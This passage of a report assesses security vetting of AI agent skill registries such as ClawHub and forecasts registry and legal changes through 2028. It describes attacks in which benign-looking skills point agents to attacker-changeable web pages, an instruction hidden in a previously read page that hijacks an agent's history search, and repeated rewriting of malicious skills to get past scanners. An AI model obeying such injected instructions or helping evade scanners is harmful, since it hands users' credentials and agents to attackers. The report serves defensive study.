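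| skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 | 70 seconds | $506 | Yang and colleagues |

Skill-vetter caught slightly more malicious skills with GPT-5.4, the most expensive option, than with Qwen3.6 (95% against 93%), but it also wrongly flagged far more harmless ones (31% against 6%). At Qwen3.6's lower price, SkillsMP could check all four million of its skill files for under $5,000, so cost is not a good reason to have no scanner.

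Scanners can also make human review practical by reducing the number of reviewers needed. When Huang and colleagues set SkillScreen to catch 99% of malicious skills, including kinds of attack absent from its training data, it wrongly flagged about 23% of harmless ones. At that rate, one person instead of five could have reviewed the new skills that ClawHub received in early summer, and nine or ten instead of 42 could have handled 2,000 updates a day.

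Registries also have easy improvements left to make. Yang and colleagues found that none of the registries they studied used skill-vetter, the best detector in their test. They improved its average score in eight of nine settings just by rewriting its prompt to address the mistakes they had found.

### What a cheap scan cannot settle

The same studies show how easily a scanner can misjudge prose. SkillScreen wrongly flagged about half of harmless skills when they came from collections unlike those in its training data. One such collection contained 90 pairs of skills that differed only in their commands, which were harmless in one version and destructive in the other. SkillScreen flagged both versions every time, so it was evidently reacting to the surrounding text and not to the commands. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the harmless versions. But it missed 28% of malicious skills in the main test,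 and catching 99% of them would have meant also flagging most of the harmless skills.

Legitimate skills can also contain code that looks malicious. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes a workaround in Anthropic's official skills for Office documents that would look highly suspicious if its author had not explained it. Attackers can use false explanations to get malicious code past a scanner that accepts them, but a scanner that ignores explanations will block useful skills. Browser and app reviewers faced the same dilemma, but they could test the effects of much of the code they reviewed. What a skill's instructions do depends on how a model interprets them during a particular task.

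Even a correct review verdict can become outdated if a skill relies on outside instructions that somebody can change later. Li and colleagues cite a scan of 142,836 published skills by the company AIR Security, which found that 17,822 of them, about one in eight, sent agents to such instructions. Those skills had been installed 6.7 million times. In June 2026 AIR Security's researchers demonstrated the danger with a skill that contained nothing malicious but pointed agents to a web page the researchers controlled. Every scanner they tried passed the skill. After it had also passed review, they changed the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents.

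Registries also have trouble withdrawing a bad skill. The campaign that Zenity Labs exposed ran throughout July 2026 on the catalogue skills.sh. According to Li and colleagues, the platforms removed the listings within twelve hours of learning about them, but copies stayed in other catalogues and on users' machines. The skill format has no recall mechanism like the one that let Google delete DroidDream from phones remotely. The installed copies could still reach the passwords and cloud credentials that the campaign was collecting.

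Prompt injection does not require a malicious skill. Gandhi and colleagues tested two benign skills by different authors, one that searched an agent's past conversations and one that sent Slack messages. Their scanner had found nothing wrong with either skill on its own. They hid an instruction in a web page that the agent had supposedly read in an earlier session. When the agent later searched its history, GPT-5.2-Codex followed the instruction in two of twelve runs and GLM-5 in seven. Newer models may resist better, but perfect vetting of both skills would not have prevented the attack.

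Attackers can use language models too, for example to rewrite a skill repeatedly until a scanner passes it. Researchers at Trail of Bits got four malicious skills past registry scanners, and needed less than an hour to make three of them. In a test of automated rewriting, Huang and colleagues paraphrased 200 malicious skills, and SkillScreen caught almost as many as before. However, they did not keep revising the text in response to SkillScreen's scores, as a determined attacker would.

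### Three expectations for agents

Li and colleagues give the best reasons to expect agent frameworks to become secure as slowly as earlier ecosystems did. They argue that the worst weaknesses are in the skill format, such as an approval that never expires and a list of tools that restricts nothing. The Agentic AI Foundation now governs the format, and several dozen products use it, so fixing it would require many companies to change their software. Chrome's change of extension format was slow even though Google alone controlled it. Li and colleagues also note that a fix can be inconvenient. If approval covered only one version of a skill, users would have to approve every update, and many would probably stop reading the prompts.

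OpenClaw's developers are more hopeful that agents can harden quickly, and ClawHub's record supports that view. OpenClaw has also announced a release channel with long-term support and a mode that reviews commands before the agent runs them. Microsoft, which has built a product called Autopilot on OpenClaw, contributes to the project and has good reason to help secure it. But the review mode is optional, like the sandbox before it, so it won't protect people who never change their settings.

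Trail of Bits expects scanners to improve, but only enough to help "at the margins", not to make open marketplaces safe. It advises organisations to choose their skills from curated collections. The company publishes such a collection itself, but it bases its argument on attackers being able to keep testing their skills against public scanners. Of the three views, this is the closest to a published forecast, although Trail of Bits gives no date or probability that would make it checkable later.

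The evidence fits this last view best. ClawHub shows that a registry can add checks much faster than npm did, so it is already unlikely to simply repeat the slow pattern. But the July campaign, the changing web pages and the hidden instructions all reached agents by routes that a scan before publication doesn't cover. Trail of Bits still goes too far in implying that scanning makes little difference, since a cheap scanner with a limit on uploads would stop many mass-produced malicious skills.

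The forecast would change most if OpenClaw's developers turned the sandbox on by default. That would limit the damage from malicious skills, fetched instructions and prompt injection, even if nobody recognised the attack.

### What governments could change

US and EU bodies are working on security standards for agents, and China has restricted the use of OpenClaw. Standards are not binding by themselves, but they would matter more if governments and large companies refused to buy agents that failed to meet them, or if European regulators accepted them as evidence that a manufacturer had complied with the Cyber Resilience Act. Standards could also settle technical questions that no single registry can settle, such as how to recall a skill from every product that has installed it.

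The Chinese restrictions affect who runs OpenClaw but don't change what ClawHub must check, so they could quickly reduce the number of victims without changing the registry. They might also push people towards company-run agents, whose owners are easier to regulate.

The Cyber Resilience Act goes further because its duties are compulsory. If the OpenClaw Foundation counts as an open-source steward, it may already have to report attacks on the software. Companies that sell agent software in the EU will have to meet the Act's main security requirements from December 2027. Neither duty requires a registry to inspect third-party skills before users install them.

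### Forecasts for the end of 2027 and 2028

The probabilities below are this report's own estimates as of early December 2026. They start from the historical rates where those exist, and the adjustments are judgement calls.

| Forecast | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub still holds every new release until its checks pass | 88–96% | 80–93% | Publishing a harmless test skill and trying to install it while its audit is pending |
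| The MCP registry, SkillsMP or skills.sh holds all new listings until a scan passes | 30–50% | 45–70% | The same test on each registry |
| ClawHub makes every publisher prove their identity or log in with a second factor | 8–20% | 18–35% | ClawHub's publishing rules and an attempt to publish from a new account |
| Malicious skills make up less than 0.5% of ClawHub | 75–90% | 75–90% | A repeat of Zhao and colleagues' test on a full copy of the registry |
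| Researchers document a campaign that year in which malicious skills reach at least 100,000 installations | 70–88% | 65–88% | A technical report with the catalogue's installation counts |
| A law in force in the US, EU or China requires registries to check agent add-ons before installation | 1–3% | 2–6% | The text of the law |
| The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply to agent software sold in the EU | 85–95% | 93–98% | The Act's application date and scope |

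**Mandatory vetting.** ClawHub now requires a security review, so Li and colleagues' statement that the major marketplaces require none no longer applies to it. ClawHub will probably keep this rule because honest authors have already adapted to it. The main risk is that its developers respond to scanner failures or long queues by letting some releases through before their audits finish. OpenClaw lists both "Pending" and "Error" among its audit results, so a test should cover releases whose audits never finish.

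If each of the other three registries has the historical 12% chance of adopting vetting by the end of 2027, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%. The same calculation gives about 53% for the end of 2028. Cheap scanners should raise these figures. But the MCP registry's maintainers have chosen to leave scanning to others, and SkillsMP and skills.sh mostly list files that skill authors keep on GitHub. Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 skills that were still in marketplace indexes after their files had disappeared from the repositories. A registry that doesn't store the files can delay a listing, but it can't easily stop an author from changing the skill afterwards.

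**Publisher verification.** The time Chrome's store, npm and Google Play took to add verification, together with ClawHub's wait so far, implies about an 8% chance that ClawHub will add it by the end of 2027 and 15% by the end of 2028. This report's estimates are slightly higher because OpenAI already verifies its plugin publishers and ClawHub could add a login requirement without building much. Checking identity documents would be harder, since OpenClaw currently handles name disputes through public posts and tells people not to include such documents, which suggests that it has no private process for checking them.

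**Incidents.** In April, Zhao and colleagues counted 0.95% of the registry's skills as malicious. Almost all of those skills were no longer identifiable three months later. The registry held more than 85,000 skills when Yang and colleagues collected their data, so attackers would need over 425 malicious ones to reach 0.5%. They uploaded similar numbers in February, but ClawHub now limits mass uploads. A repeat of the test might still miss skills that become harmful only after they fetch something from the web.

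One popular skill is enough for a large campaign. The July campaign is the only documented one above 100,000 installations in the format's first fourteen months. If such campaigns occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a year is about 58%. The estimate is higher than this because more people are using skills and more researchers are looking for attacks. Attackers can also inflate installation counts, which lowers the estimate because a campaign may appear to pass the threshold without reaching that many people. The 2028 range is slightly wider because safer default settings might have reached most users by then.

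**Legal duties.** The older ecosystems set no precedent for a law requiring registries to check add-ons. Even if legislators passed one tomorrow, it would take effect after the end of 2028 if it allowed the same three-year preparation period as the Cyber Resilience Act. China might act faster through an administrative order, and that possibility accounts for much of the small probability in the table. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties are far more likely to take effect on time because they are already law, although legislators could still postpone them.
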